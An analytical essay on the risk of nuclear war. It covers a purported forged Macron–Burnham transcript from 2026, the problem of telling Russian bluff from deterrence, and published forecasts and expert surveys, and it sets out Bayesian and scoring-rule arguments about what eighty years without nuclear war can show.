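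Moscow offered little support for its claim that the transcript was real. Peskov defended the claim by saying that Russia "knows how Europe's elites think", according to Meduza's *Europe wants a seat at Ukraine peace talks* (2026). The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had "all grounds" to believe the transcript was real but gave no evidence, according to The New Indian Express' *Russia summons envoys over Macron-Burnham 'fake' transcript* (2026). Dmitry Medvedev raised the possibility of a nuclear strike while conceding that the text might be fake.

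Russia summoned the British and French ambassadors. In a joint statement published by Downing Street (2026), the two governments denied that the call took place, called the affair a "crude attempt at disinformation" and told Russia to stop its "irresponsible nuclear threats". A spokeswoman for Burnham said his office publishes summaries of all his calls with other leaders, according to Xinhua's *Britain, France deny purported phone call over Ukraine conflict* (2026). The denials are weak evidence on their own, because governments would also deny a real conversation. But the transcript is almost certainly a forgery, given its anonymous origin, its odd language and how quickly Russian officials endorsed it.

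It is harder to establish who forged the Macron–Burnham conversation. Meduza's sources close to the Kremlin named the Social Design Agency, a group of political consultants who work for Putin's administration. The sources are anonymous, but the agency has a record of such operations abroad. According to Meduza's *How Russian propaganda is using a fake Macron–Burnham conversation to frighten Russians* (2026), one theory is that Moscow wanted to keep Europe out of the peace talks, and another is that it wanted to prepare Russians for new restrictions at home.

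Russia's use of the forged transcript may be evidence of its own intentions, though the transcript is not evidence of what Macron and Burnham are planning. The most worrying possibility is that Moscow was preparing an excuse for military action around Kaliningrad. On 3 December, Russia's Defence Ministry claimed there was a plan to isolate the region with drones by early 2027 and promised to keep the Baltic shipping lanes open with all available forces. A deputy prime minister said Kaliningrad had enough supplies for a siege.

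Past cases give little guidance on whether such claims lead to action. Russia accused Ukraine of planning an offensive in the Donbas in February 2022 and then invaded, but it did nothing more about its claim that October that Ukraine was building a dirty bomb. Before the invasion, Russia had also massed well over 100,000 troops on Ukraine's border, which was much better evidence of a coming attack than the accusation. No comparable movement around Kaliningrad had been reported by early December 2026.

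Peskov soon sounded calmer. RT's *Kremlin* (2026) reports that on 6 December he repeated the charge of planning a nuclear war, but added that European leaders had held similar conversations before and had never gone beyond talking. A government that really believed two nuclear powers were about to attack it would probably not dismiss their earlier plans so lightly, and would probably disperse its bombers or send more submarines to sea. His remark makes it more likely that the affair was mainly about the peace talks.

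The forgery could still add to the danger if military officers or political leaders believe it. An officer in Kaliningrad who has spent a week hearing that a blockade is coming may be quicker to mistake an ordinary NATO patrol for one. Leaders can also find it harder to compromise with governments they have publicly accused of plotting nuclear war.

### Danger, bluff and successful deterrence

Russia's threats are weaker evidence that the danger is high than some people think. Governments tend to make threats when something is going wrong for them, as in September 2022, but most of the evidence of danger comes from the trouble itself, which observers can usually see without the threat. Someone who already knew that the Russian army was retreating from Kharkiv learned little more from Putin's assurance that he was not bluffing. Threats may also add to the danger, because a leader who makes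 many of them may come to feel that he has to carry one out.

Others think that more than four years of unfulfilled threats prove Russia is bluffing. On the first day of the invasion, Putin warned outsiders that if they interfered, they would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Western governments then sent Ukraine long-range rockets, tanks and fighter aircraft, and later let it fire some of their missiles into Russia. Russian officials had warned against many of these steps, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that Russia does not regard such deliveries as a reason for nuclear war, and governments that delayed them for fear of one were probably too cautious.

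The standard reply is that a successful deterrent threat looks the same as a bluff, because no nuclear attack follows in either case. The chance of seeing no attack is close to 100% whether the threat is a bluff or is sincere and the opponent gives way. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so the peaceful outcome doesn't help distinguish them.

The reply is correct only for threats whose condition was never met. NATO has not sent its armies to fight in Ukraine, and Biden said in March 2022 that a direct clash with Russia would be World War III. Russia's threat may well have worked there, although Biden might have kept American troops out of the war anyway. But the West did supply the tanks and missiles Russia had warned against, and Russia could have carried out those threats. NATO's restraint over troops therefore doesn't show that the threats about tanks were sincere.

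Schelling's argument also weakens the case that Russia was bluffing. Russia may have been threatening to let the risk of nuclear war grow with each delivery, rather than threatening a certain nuclear response. That risk may have grown a little each time without leading to nuclear use. As with the attacks that tested Russia's 2024 doctrine, the absence of nuclear use rules out a high risk each time but not a small one.

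Telling successful deterrence from bluff requires evidence from inside both governments, such as orders, plans and records of what leaders feared. Historians have some of this evidence for 1962 but almost none for the war in Ukraine. Until they have more, the best course is to look for signals that are hard to fake. In October 1962, photographs of missile sites convinced Kennedy that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba, but the public signals of late 2026 were almost entirely verbal.

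Khrushchev's record shows the danger of relying too heavily on a leader's past bluffs. In 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin but let the deadline pass, and in 1961 he set another and dropped that too. The first missiles were already in Cuba on 19 September 1962, when American intelligence analysts judged that he was unlikely to put nuclear missiles there, partly because that would be a much greater risk than the Soviet Union had been willing to take before.

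## What experts and forecasters estimate in numbers

In autumn 2022, while American officials were assessing Russian threats and intercepted conversations, several groups of forecasters published probabilities of nuclear war. The best-known estimates ranged from 1.6% to 17%, partly because the groups were forecasting different events over different periods.

### The forecasts of 2022

Samotsvety, a small group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, published its estimates on 3 October 2022 and corrected an error in them the next day. The seven members who took part gave a combined estimate of a 5.3% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, and 16% within a year. If Russia did so, they put the chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine in the following year at 9.6%. Together, the 16% and 9.6% estimates imply about a 1.6% chance that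 Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine and the conflict would then spread.

The members behind these averages disagreed widely. One put the chance of nuclear use within a year at 0.5% and another at 42%. Their estimates of the chance that it would then spread ran from one in 100,000 to 40%.

Two weeks later the Swift Centre, which publishes forecasts by a panel of forecasters with good track records, asked the broader question of whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in Europe as an act of hostility before 30 April 2023. The panel's median answer was 9%, with a range of 5% to 20%, according to the Centre's article in UnHerd (2022).

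The panel also estimated how the risk, normally 1.3% a month, would change if Russia lost particular places. It estimated 5.1% for the month after Ukraine retook the city of Melitopol and 5.5% for the month after Ukraine retook Chaplynka, a town near Crimea. But if Russia lost all of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, the estimate was only 1.2%. One forecaster reasoned that Russia would by then have essentially lost the war and would gain nothing from using a nuclear weapon.

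The panel put the chance of nuclear use at 3.2% in the month after a complete Russian loss of the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions. American intelligence reportedly put it at 50% if the Russian lines there collapsed. The panel's estimate leaves out any use during the collapse, before the month began, but a fifteenfold gap is hard to explain by that difference alone.

The highest of the well-known estimates, from the physicist Tegmark (2022), put the chance of all-out nuclear war at about 17%. *Why I think there's a one-in-six chance* multiplied three probabilities: 30% that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, 80% that NATO would respond with a conventional attack on Russia, and 70% that the fighting would then grow into all-out nuclear war. Tegmark called such a war "imminent" but gave no time frame. Readers objected to his assumption that Putin would almost certainly fall from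 power if he accepted defeat, pointing out that Saddam Hussein had survived two failed invasions. Tegmark replied that he would consider lowering his 30%.

Tegmark's result is more than ten times Samotsvety's 1.6%, mostly because he thought a first nuclear explosion was much more likely to lead to a wider war. His 30% for nuclear use in Ukraine is only about twice Samotsvety's 16%. But if that happened, he put the chance of all-out war at 56% (80% × 70%), while Samotsvety put the chance of any nuclear conflict beyond Ukraine at 9.6%.

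Forecasting websites collected estimates from larger crowds. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022) drew 129 forecasters between 6 October and 6 November, whose combined estimate was 7.7%. Over the following month, as Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson, the crowd's estimate was 4.3%. A nuclear test would have counted, so these figures are not estimates of an attack alone. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 April 2023, will Russia detonate a nuclear device* (2022) drew 264 forecasters, whose final combined forecast was 0.49%. That forecast dates from the end of the period, when Russia had almost no time left to detonate a device, so it does not show how worried the forecasters were in October.

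In the first weeks of the war, Metaculus recruited thirteen of its best forecasters to estimate the risk for the rest of 2022. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives their median estimate as 0.35% for a full-scale nuclear exchange, defined as the United States and Russia each launching at least 100 warheads. They thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely cause, while the October forecasters worried mainly about a deliberate Russian decision.

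| Forecasters | Date in 2022 | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 24 March | The US and Russia each launch at least 100 warheads | To the end of 2022 | 0.35% |
| Samotsvety | 3–4 October | Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | One year | 16% |
| Samotsvety | 3–4 October | Nuclear conflict spreads from Ukraine | Up to two years | 1.6% |
| Tegmark | October | Major US–Russian nuclear war | None given | 17% |
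| Swift Centre, in UnHerd | 17 October | Hostile nuclear detonation in Europe | About six months | 9% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | October–November | Russia tests or uses a nuclear weapon | One month | 7.7% |

Samotsvety's 16% is for the use of a single nuclear weapon in Ukraine, while Tegmark's 17% is for a war that might kill most people on Earth. The similar figures therefore don't show that the forecasters agreed.

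### The survey on nuclear catastrophe by 2045

Experts on nuclear weapons had mostly avoided giving probabilities. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 of them how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, the hundredth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. They also asked 41 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range political questions. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among a sample of the American public.

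The participants took the task seriously. The median participant spent nine hours on the two parts of the survey and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. But most lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from Eastern Europe or East Asia, where two of the most likely wars would start.

They considered a war between Russia and NATO the most likely cause of such a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly over that war, a war between China and the United States, and conflicts on the Korean peninsula, between India and Pakistan, and between Israel and Iran. The 5% therefore includes the risk of nuclear wars that are not between great powers.

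In the median participant's view, fighting between Russia and NATO would make such a catastrophe three times as likely. For an expert who started at 5%, that means 15%. Experts gave such a conflict a 5% chance and superforecasters 1.8%. They considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan much more probable, at 25% by 2030 according to the median expert, and thought it would roughly double the risk. These estimates imply that even if Russia and NATO fought, the world would probably still reach 2045 without a nuclear catastrophe. Tegmark gave a NATO attack on Russia a 70% chance of ending in all-out nuclear war. He was considering a much worse situation, in which Russia had already used a nuclear weapon, but he and the median expert still disagree about how well governments can stop a war once it has begun.

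The survey also asked what would reduce the risk. The median expert thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut it by a quarter, but summits between adversaries made no difference to the median participant's forecast. By that forecast, the 2026 meetings between American and Russian leaders would not be expected to lower the risk.

Alexander Sorg presented an article with the same medians, 5% and 1%, at Harvard in October 2025, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025). He described the same two-part survey design, so the article appears to be a fuller account of the 2024 results rather than a second measurement. Williams and colleagues published their results more than a year before New START expired and two years before Russian missiles landed in Poland, so their figures cannot show whether those events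 changed anyone's estimate.

### Why 5% cannot be set beside Kennedy's odds

Williams and colleagues published the survey a little over twenty years before the start of 2045. If the risk is the same in every year, the experts' 5% implies this hazard rate:

h = −ln(0.95) / 20.2 ≈ 0.0025, or about 0.25% a year

The superforecasters' 1% is about 0.05% a year. Even the low end of Kennedy's odds for October 1962, one in three, is more than 130 times an annual risk of 0.25%, but that ratio doesn't show that the crisis was 130 times as dangerous as a year today.

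Kennedy was judging the risk of war in a crisis that had already begun. The experts were estimating the risk of at least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons, averaged over two decades that would include many quiet years. Their average is compatible with occasional crises as bad as Cuba. If a confrontation with a 10% chance of killing 10 million people occurred once every forty years, it would account for the experts' entire 0.25% a year, even with no risk between confrontations. To compare their estimate with Kennedy's, someone would have to ask them about a particular crisis at its height.

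Earlier surveys listed by Williams and colleagues do not provide a trend either. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists about the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their median of 20% equals about 2.2% a year. In 1997 eleven nuclear experts gave a median of 29% for the use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, or about 0.7% a year. The 2024 estimate of 0.25% a year is almost nine-tenths lower than the 2005 one, but this does not show that experts thought the danger had fallen, because Lugar's survey would have counted a single bomb in a single city and the 2024 survey probably would not have.

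Just after the invasion of Ukraine, 34% of American adults thought a nuclear war very or fairly likely within ten years. Two years later, 67% gave that answer to the same question. This rise in worry could reflect the news people were reading as much as any change in the danger.

### Three workshops on escalation

*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study in which Carnegie researchers asked about particular crises, which a long-run average leaves out. In 2024 they held one-day workshops on North Korea in Washington, on Russia in London and on China at Stanford. Thirty-six people completed the exercise, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters.

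Each workshop dealt with four invented crises set in 2029, and in every one 25 people had already died. In a Korean example, the United States prepares to base nuclear warheads in South Korea, and North Korea fires on allied aircraft during an exercise. The allies destroy the missile battery, killing 12 soldiers. North Korean missiles then hit the air base where the warheads are to go and kill 13 more people. Participants estimated how likely the crisis was to climb from there through five levels:

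1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
5. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against an American state.

They could also give probabilities for jumps that skipped a level. A demonstration blast or test outside the adversary's own territory counted as use.

For one of the Chinese crises, their highest and lowest estimates of the chance of reaching the fifth level differed by a factor of a hundred billion billion. The researchers illustrate this by imagining the crisis replayed once a second. The wait for an all-out nuclear war would average eleven seconds by one participant's estimates, and would typically be more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

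Some of this comes from multiplying probabilities, as with B-59. If each of the five steps has a 10% chance, the chance of all five happening is 1 in 100,000; at 1% each, it is 1 in 10 billion.

Participants also disagreed about the route a crisis would take. In discussion, most stressed how hard escalation is to predict, but their numbers implied a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would follow the route they each thought most likely, out of sixteen possible ones. For every crisis, they chose at least five different routes as the most likely. In one Korean case, a participant was 99.999% sure that an all-out war would come by a direct jump from the initial crisis to an attack on an American state. Another was certain that it would pass through every level in turn, so at least one of them was badly overconfident.

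Participants agreed more about what would follow a first nuclear explosion. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was most likely to end after the adversary used nuclear weapons regionally, and least likely to end with an attack on an American state. This fits Samotsvety's view better than Moniz and Nunn's. The broad definition of use affects the result because it includes demonstrations, and participants generally doubted that Washington would answer a demonstration with a nuclear weapon.

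The researchers wanted to learn whether crises with North Korea, Russia or China were the most dangerous, but the answers varied too much for differences between the countries to be statistically significant. They later acknowledged that holding each workshop on a different country had made comparison harder. Because specialists with carefully prepared scenarios could not rank three opponents in the same year, a similar exercise is unlikely to show whether the present is more dangerous than 1962.

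The researchers still think forecasting is worth doing. They attribute the spread mainly to real disagreement among informed people about how escalation works, a disagreement that vague language had hidden. They advise forecasters to round their figures to one significant digit, or even the nearest power of ten, and to publish the uncertainty prominently. They want leaders who receive an estimate from an intelligence agency to ask for the range of individual opinions behind it. Biden would have learned much more from such a range in 2022 than from 50% alone.

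They are probably too quick to rule out the method as a cause. Some participants did not understand conditional probability when they arrived, and a few still struggled with it during the exercise. Someone uncomfortable with very small numbers may write 0.001 to mean "very unlikely" with no reason to prefer it to 0.00001. Some of the twenty orders of magnitude must come from this, though nobody knows how many.

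### Experts, superforecasters and the memory of the Cold War

In Williams and colleagues' survey, the experts' median estimate was five times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute had found a smaller difference two years earlier, in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields who took part tried to change each other's minds. For the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the nuclear experts' median was 8% and the superforecasters' was 4%. For the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, the medians were 4.5% and 4%, though only four nuclear experts answered. In the Carnegie workshops, the researchers found no relationship between people's expertise and how likely they thought escalation was.

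Each group's work could bias its estimates. Experts spend their careers studying how deterrence might fail, and they have a professional interest in their subject being important. Superforecasters have learned that dramatic changes usually do not happen, which can lead them to miss the ones that do. One member of Samotsvety noted that superforecasters who failed to predict the invasion of Ukraine had relied too much on certain base rates and underestimated Putin's willingness to take big risks.

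People's forecasts also seem to depend on what they believe about the Cold War. Teams in the 2022 tournament disagreed about how often nuclear weapons had been used in comparable situations, and one team reported that members with higher forecasts tended to give more weight to Cold War near misses. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found the same pattern in answers that 34 people gave in 1997 (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). Participants who considered deterrence fragile counted more times when the Cold War had nearly turned nuclear. They also gave much higher odds of nuclear war in the following decades, with a correlation of 0.77 for the hundred-year forecast.

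This makes it hard to use such surveys to compare the present with the Cuban crisis. People who believe the world barely survived 1962 will tend to give a higher probability for the next twenty years than people who think Kennedy and Khrushchev had the crisis under control. The forecasts are partly opinions about 1962, so they are not independent evidence of how much has changed since.

The 1997 data are also evidence that experts don't always exaggerate the risk. Specialists in nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, gave an average 5% chance of nuclear use in combat over the next ten years, while the other participants gave 13%.

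### What a good track record proves

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months, such as whether a government would fall by the end of the year. Frequent answers let forecasters learn from their mistakes and let others check their accuracy, but neither is possible with a question about 2045.

Tetlock and colleagues offer the best available evidence on whether political forecasts can be accurate over such long periods. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had asked small groups of specialists and well-informed non-specialists which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next five, ten and twenty-five years. The last answers came in only in 2022. The researchers measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score, which for each forecast is:

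(f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

On proliferation questions, specialists did better, averaging 0.034 against 0.057 for non-specialists. On border changes, specialists averaged 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, so expertise did not help. Accuracy fell as the period lengthened for both subjects, and it fell two and a half times as fast for borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over twenty-five years, but only on some questions, and the study cannot show whether nuclear war is one of them. Nuclear war is more like border changes in that both often depend on sudden decisions in a crisis, whereas a bomb programme takes years and leaves traces. Tetlock and colleagues warn that they had few participants, who answered in a hurry, and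 that they had chosen easy questions from a placid period.

Their participants also had to choose from a scale that had no option between 0 and 10%, so someone who believed that a nuclear war had a 4% chance could not give that answer. Tetlock had told them to round down if a probability seemed closer to zero, and 65% of all their answers were zero.

#### Scoring rare events

Some of the Swift Centre's forecasts from October 2022 show what an ordinary test looks like. The panel gave Ukraine a 71% chance of retaking Sievierodonetsk before April 2023, 48% for Melitopol, 44% for Chaplynka and 21% for Mariupol. Ukraine retook none of them. The four Brier scores average 0.24, about what the panel would have got by answering 50% every time. (All four depended on whether Ukraine's advance continued, so this is closer to one mistake than to four.)

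On the nuclear question, the same panel did very well by the same measure, scoring 0.008 with its forecast of 9%. But the panel member who said 5% scored 0.0025 and the one who said 20% scored 0.04, and all three would count as good scores on an ordinary question. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, everyone who called it unlikely scores well, and anyone who called it impossible scores best.

The forecasts for 2045 are even harder to tell apart. The median superforecaster gave a 99% chance of no catastrophe by then, and the median expert gave 95%. If no catastrophe occurs, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, in favour of the superforecasters. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters a 51% chance of being right. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 73 such periods without a catastrophe, or nearly 1,500 years.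 A catastrophe would favour the experts by 5 to 1.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend using the logarithmic score for such forecasts. A forecast of probability f scores −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, and lower is again better. If a nuclear catastrophe occurred, forecasts of 1% and 5% would get nearly the same Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.90, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 3.0. The logarithmic score penalizes forecasters much more for dismissing a disaster that then happens, so they have less reason to round a small probability down to zero. As long as no catastrophe happens, though, a careful forecast of 1% and a careless one still get the same score.

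Forecasters could in principle earn trust on nuclear war by accurately forecasting many other unlikely events, but checking a record of 1% forecasts takes several hundred questions. By March 2022, Metaculus had resolved only three questions about nuclear threats and twenty about armed conflict. For most of its nuclear questions that month, the site did not accept answers below 1%, so estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 were indistinguishable.

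The same forecasters can give different estimates when a question is asked differently. Samotsvety multiplied its monthly probabilities for each step of escalation from Ukraine to London and got a 0.02% chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London. When its members estimated the chance for October directly, their combined answer was 0.066%, about three times as high, although the direct question covered a shorter period. The direct estimate may be higher partly because it included routes to war that did not begin in Ukraine.

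### Whether to use the numbers anyway

Before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at 30%. Williams and colleagues write that the Chiefs described this to Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good. They also cite a survey in which readers understood "a real possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%. An official who calls the risk of nuclear war "real" or "growing" therefore gives others almost nothing to agree or disagree with. Someone who gives a number has to choose an event and a deadline, and others can ask why the number isn't ten times smaller.

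James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, came to accept part of this argument. In March 2022 he publicly doubted that anyone could estimate the likelihood of nuclear use. He did not object to forecasting in general, and had organised expert forecasts of North Korean nuclear tests. In "How I Learned to Stop Worrying and (Sort Of) Love Nuclear Forecasting", published on Metaculus in April 2023, he explained that he had been doubtful because only one war had involved nuclear weapons, and it offered few lessons.

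Other specialists still opposed such estimates. *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a Brookings commentary from October 2022, argues against them by pointing to the gap between Kennedy's odds and Bundy's one in a hundred. If two men in the same room could differ so much, outsiders sixty years later are unlikely to do better. Numbers can also look more exact than they are. Samotsvety listed its monthly estimate as 5.303%, the average of seven opinions that ranged from 0.1% to 27%. Headlines can also easily omit the conditions attached to an estimate, as happened with the 50% estimate from 2022.

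A probability can be useful in a decision even if nobody believes it is accurate. In a 2022 article for CNN, Peter Scoblic and David Mandel suggested that, since nobody can know the true probability that Russia would use nuclear weapons in a war with NATO, a worried person could assume nearly the worst, such as 95%, and reason from there. If a policy makes sense at both 5% and 95%, the dispute over the probability does not matter for that decision. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras, who had found wide differences between the Lugar survey and other estimates, asked whether studying the risk could produce useful insights for policy even if it never produced a precise figure.

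The critics are right that neither headline figure, 5% or 1%, deserves much confidence. The gap between them also understates the uncertainty, because a median doesn't show the most extreme estimates. The numbers are more useful when the same people answer two related questions. An expert who tends to pick high numbers will pick them both times, so the ratio between the two answers can be informative even if neither answer is. For this reason, the finding that a Russia–NATO conflict would triple the risk is more informative than the 5% figure.

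### No common scale for 1962 and the present

Experts could also be asked to estimate the ratio of today's risk to the risk in 1962, but none of the exercises described here included that question. The Metaculus forecasters came closest when they judged their 0.35% estimate similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War, which others had put at about 0.4%. But they were comparing the early months of the war in Ukraine with an average Cold War year, not with a peak such as October 1962.

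Tetlock's participants in 1997 rated how close the superpowers had come to nuclear war on a scale from 1 to 9, and separately gave probabilities for the future. A rating of 7 can't be converted into a percentage. The comparison published from the six Cold War historians in 2022 was a ranking without probabilities.

In a better survey, each expert would estimate the chance, as of 16 October 1962, that great-power nuclear war would begin within thirteen days, using everything now known about the crisis except how it ended. They would then make the same estimate for the worst thirteen days since February 2022. Their answers for 1962 would still depend on how they interpreted the evidence about the submarine B-59 and the warheads in Cuba. But the survey would show whether experts who call the present more dangerous see more danger today than their colleagues do, or just see less danger in the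 Cuban crisis.

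## What eighty years without nuclear war can prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or judgement. Some people take these 81 years as proof that deterrence works, while others answer that luck could have produced the same record. The record rules out some very high estimates of the risk, but it is consistent with a wide range of other estimates and is almost useless for comparing one period with another.

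### Estimating a rate from no events

If the hazard rate had been a constant h, the chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war would have been exp(−81h). At 10% a year, that chance is about 1 in 3,300, so an average risk that high is very hard to believe. Statisticians conventionally reject a rate if it would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that passes this test is:

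exp(−81h) = 0.05

h = −ln(0.05) / 81 = 3.00 / 81 ≈ 0.037

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3.7% a year. There is no matching lower bound, because a rate of zero would also have produced 81 years without a nuclear war.

In effect, the test rejects only the idea that the chance of nuclear war at some point since 1945 was greater than 95%. The 3.7% bound limits only the average yearly hazard, because any set of yearly hazards that adds up to 3.00 gives the same 5% chance of peace, even if most of the total falls in one fortnight of 1962. The bound also does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3.7%.

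The bound depends slightly on the starting date. Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, so no war between two nuclear powers was possible. Counting from 1949 gives 77 years and a bound of 3.9%. Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, which gives 71 years and a bound of 4.2%.

#### Laplace, Jeffreys and the choice of prior

Getting from an upper bound to a best estimate takes a prior, which describes how likely someone considers each possible rate before looking at the record. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After n years with k wars, his rule puts the chance of war in the next year at (k + 1) / (n + 2). For 81 years and no wars:

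1 / 83 ≈ 1.2%

The British statistician Harold Jeffreys later proposed a prior that gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. It leads to the estimate (k + ½) / (n + 1), or:

0.5 / 82 ≈ 0.6%

The same record therefore supports two estimates, one twice the other. Both rules are cases of a more general formula:

estimate = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior adds *a* imaginary years of war and *b* imaginary years of peace to the real record. Laplace's rule sets both at 1, and Jeffreys' sets both at ½. Because *k* is zero, the numerator comes entirely from the prior. If there had been ten nuclear wars in 81 years, Laplace's rule would give 13.3% and Jeffreys' 12.8%, so the choice between them would matter little.

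Neither prior sensibly describes what people believed in 1945. Laplace's gives an even chance that the annual probability of nuclear war is above 50%. Someone who began by expecting one war in a thousand years, as firmly as if they had a thousand years of experience to go on (a = 1, b = 999), would now estimate 1 / 1,081, or about 0.09% a year. The record can't rule out that estimate. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 92% at a rate of 0.1% a year and 44% at 1%, so the evidence favours the lower rate by only about two to one.

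### Testing whether the risk rose in 2022

Suppose that the risk of nuclear war was 1% a year until February 2022, and that some people think Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine doubled it. About 4.8 years had passed by early December 2026. The likelihood ratio in favour of no change is:

exp(−0.01 × 4.8) / exp(−0.02 × 4.8) = 0.953 / 0.908 ≈ 1.05

Someone who had thought a doubling of the risk as likely as no change would now put the chance of a doubling at 49%, down from 50%. It would take about 300 years without nuclear war for the likelihood ratio to reach 20 to 1. Even for a tenfold increase, to 10% a year, the ratio so far is only about 1.5. At the conventional 5% level, the years since the invasion rule out only hazard rates above about 63% a year, or a 47% chance of nuclear war in any given year.

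The thirteen days of October 1962 are no more informative. If we take Kennedy's lower figure of one in three as the chance of nuclear war, a peaceful outcome was only about 1.5 times as likely under Bundy's estimate of 1% as under Kennedy's.

The absence of nuclear war is sometimes no evidence about which of the two periods was more dangerous. One historian might give the Cuban crisis a 10% chance of nuclear war and the war in Ukraine so far a 3% chance, while another reverses the figures. Their estimates give the same chance of getting through both without nuclear war, 0.90 × 0.97 = 87.3%. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and deciding which historian is right requires other evidence.

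Events that happen more often make a better test. If incidents between Russian and NATO forces had averaged two a year before the invasion, and there had been nineteen in the 4.8 years since, the evidence would favour a doubling over no change by about 35 to 1. But researchers would have to count incidents the same way before and after 2022, and newspapers now report many that they might once have ignored. The risk of nuclear war would also rise in proportion to the number of incidents only if each was as likely to escalate as before.

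### Hellman's chain of events

Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss that has so far always landed on tails, meaning no war. He argues that a coin that teetered on its edge before falling reveals more than one that dropped flat. His best example is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Before then, Concorde tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had led to a punctured fuel tank. Engineers could have seen the danger before the crash by studying those tyre failures and punctures.

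He applied this idea to nuclear war in 2008. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains the model to students step by step. It covers only crises over Cuba and multiplies four quantities:

1. The rate of events that could start such a crisis. He counted three in fifty years, or 6% a year: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe.
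2. The chance that such an event leads to a major crisis. One of the three did, so he used one-third.
3. The chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, for which he used 10% to 50%.
4. The chance that such use leads to full-scale nuclear war, again 10% to 50%.

The result is 0.06 × ⅓ × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5), or between 0.02% and 0.5% a year.

The model uses less historical information than its four steps suggest, because the first two combine into a single rate. Three possible triggers in fifty years, multiplied by one crisis per three triggers, is one crisis in fifty years, or 2% a year. If Hellman had found five possible triggers, the first step would have been 10% a year and the second one-fifth, and the product would still have been 2%. In his later chapter, Hellman prefers to estimate the rate of major crises directly, partly because fewer inputs leave less room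 for error and unconscious bias.

A rate based on a single crisis is very uncertain. The standard 95% confidence interval for one event in fifty years runs from 0.05% to 11% a year. Replacing Hellman's 2% with that interval widens his final range to between 0.0005% and 2.8% a year.

His figures for the last two steps are judgements. He acknowledged that the participants' statements supported anything from 1% to 50% for nuclear use in 1962. He set aside the low estimates because neither Bundy nor Dillon had known about the nuclear torpedoes, and few of Kennedy's advisers had thought about battlefield warheads. That is a good reason to raise Bundy's figure, but it doesn't show by how much. Using Bundy's 1% as the bottom of the range lowers the minimum estimate of annual risk tenfold, to 0.002%.

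Hellman called his range a lower bound on the risk because it leaves out every other route to war. That is correct if he did not overestimate any of the inputs. If he overestimated the danger of a Cuban crisis, correcting the error would lower the range, and adding the missing routes might only raise it back to his original estimate.

#### The estimate of 1% a year

By 2021 Hellman was using a simpler method, which estimates the risk to the nearest power of ten. He considered 10% a year too high, because at that rate the world would have been very unlikely to survive the 66 years since 1955. He considered 0.1% too low, because one major crisis every 66 years adds up to about fifteen in a thousand years, and he thought at least one of those would probably end in nuclear war. That left 1% a year, meaning anywhere from about a third of a percent to 3%.

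The argument against an annual rate of 10% is sound, but the one against 0.1% depends on how dangerous each crisis is. Hellman (2022) puts the chance that a crisis like that of 1962 escalates to full-scale nuclear war above 10%. At exactly 10%, there is a 79% chance that at least one of fifteen such crises would escalate that far. At Bundy's 1%, that chance is 14%, and a rate well below 0.1% a year would be possible.

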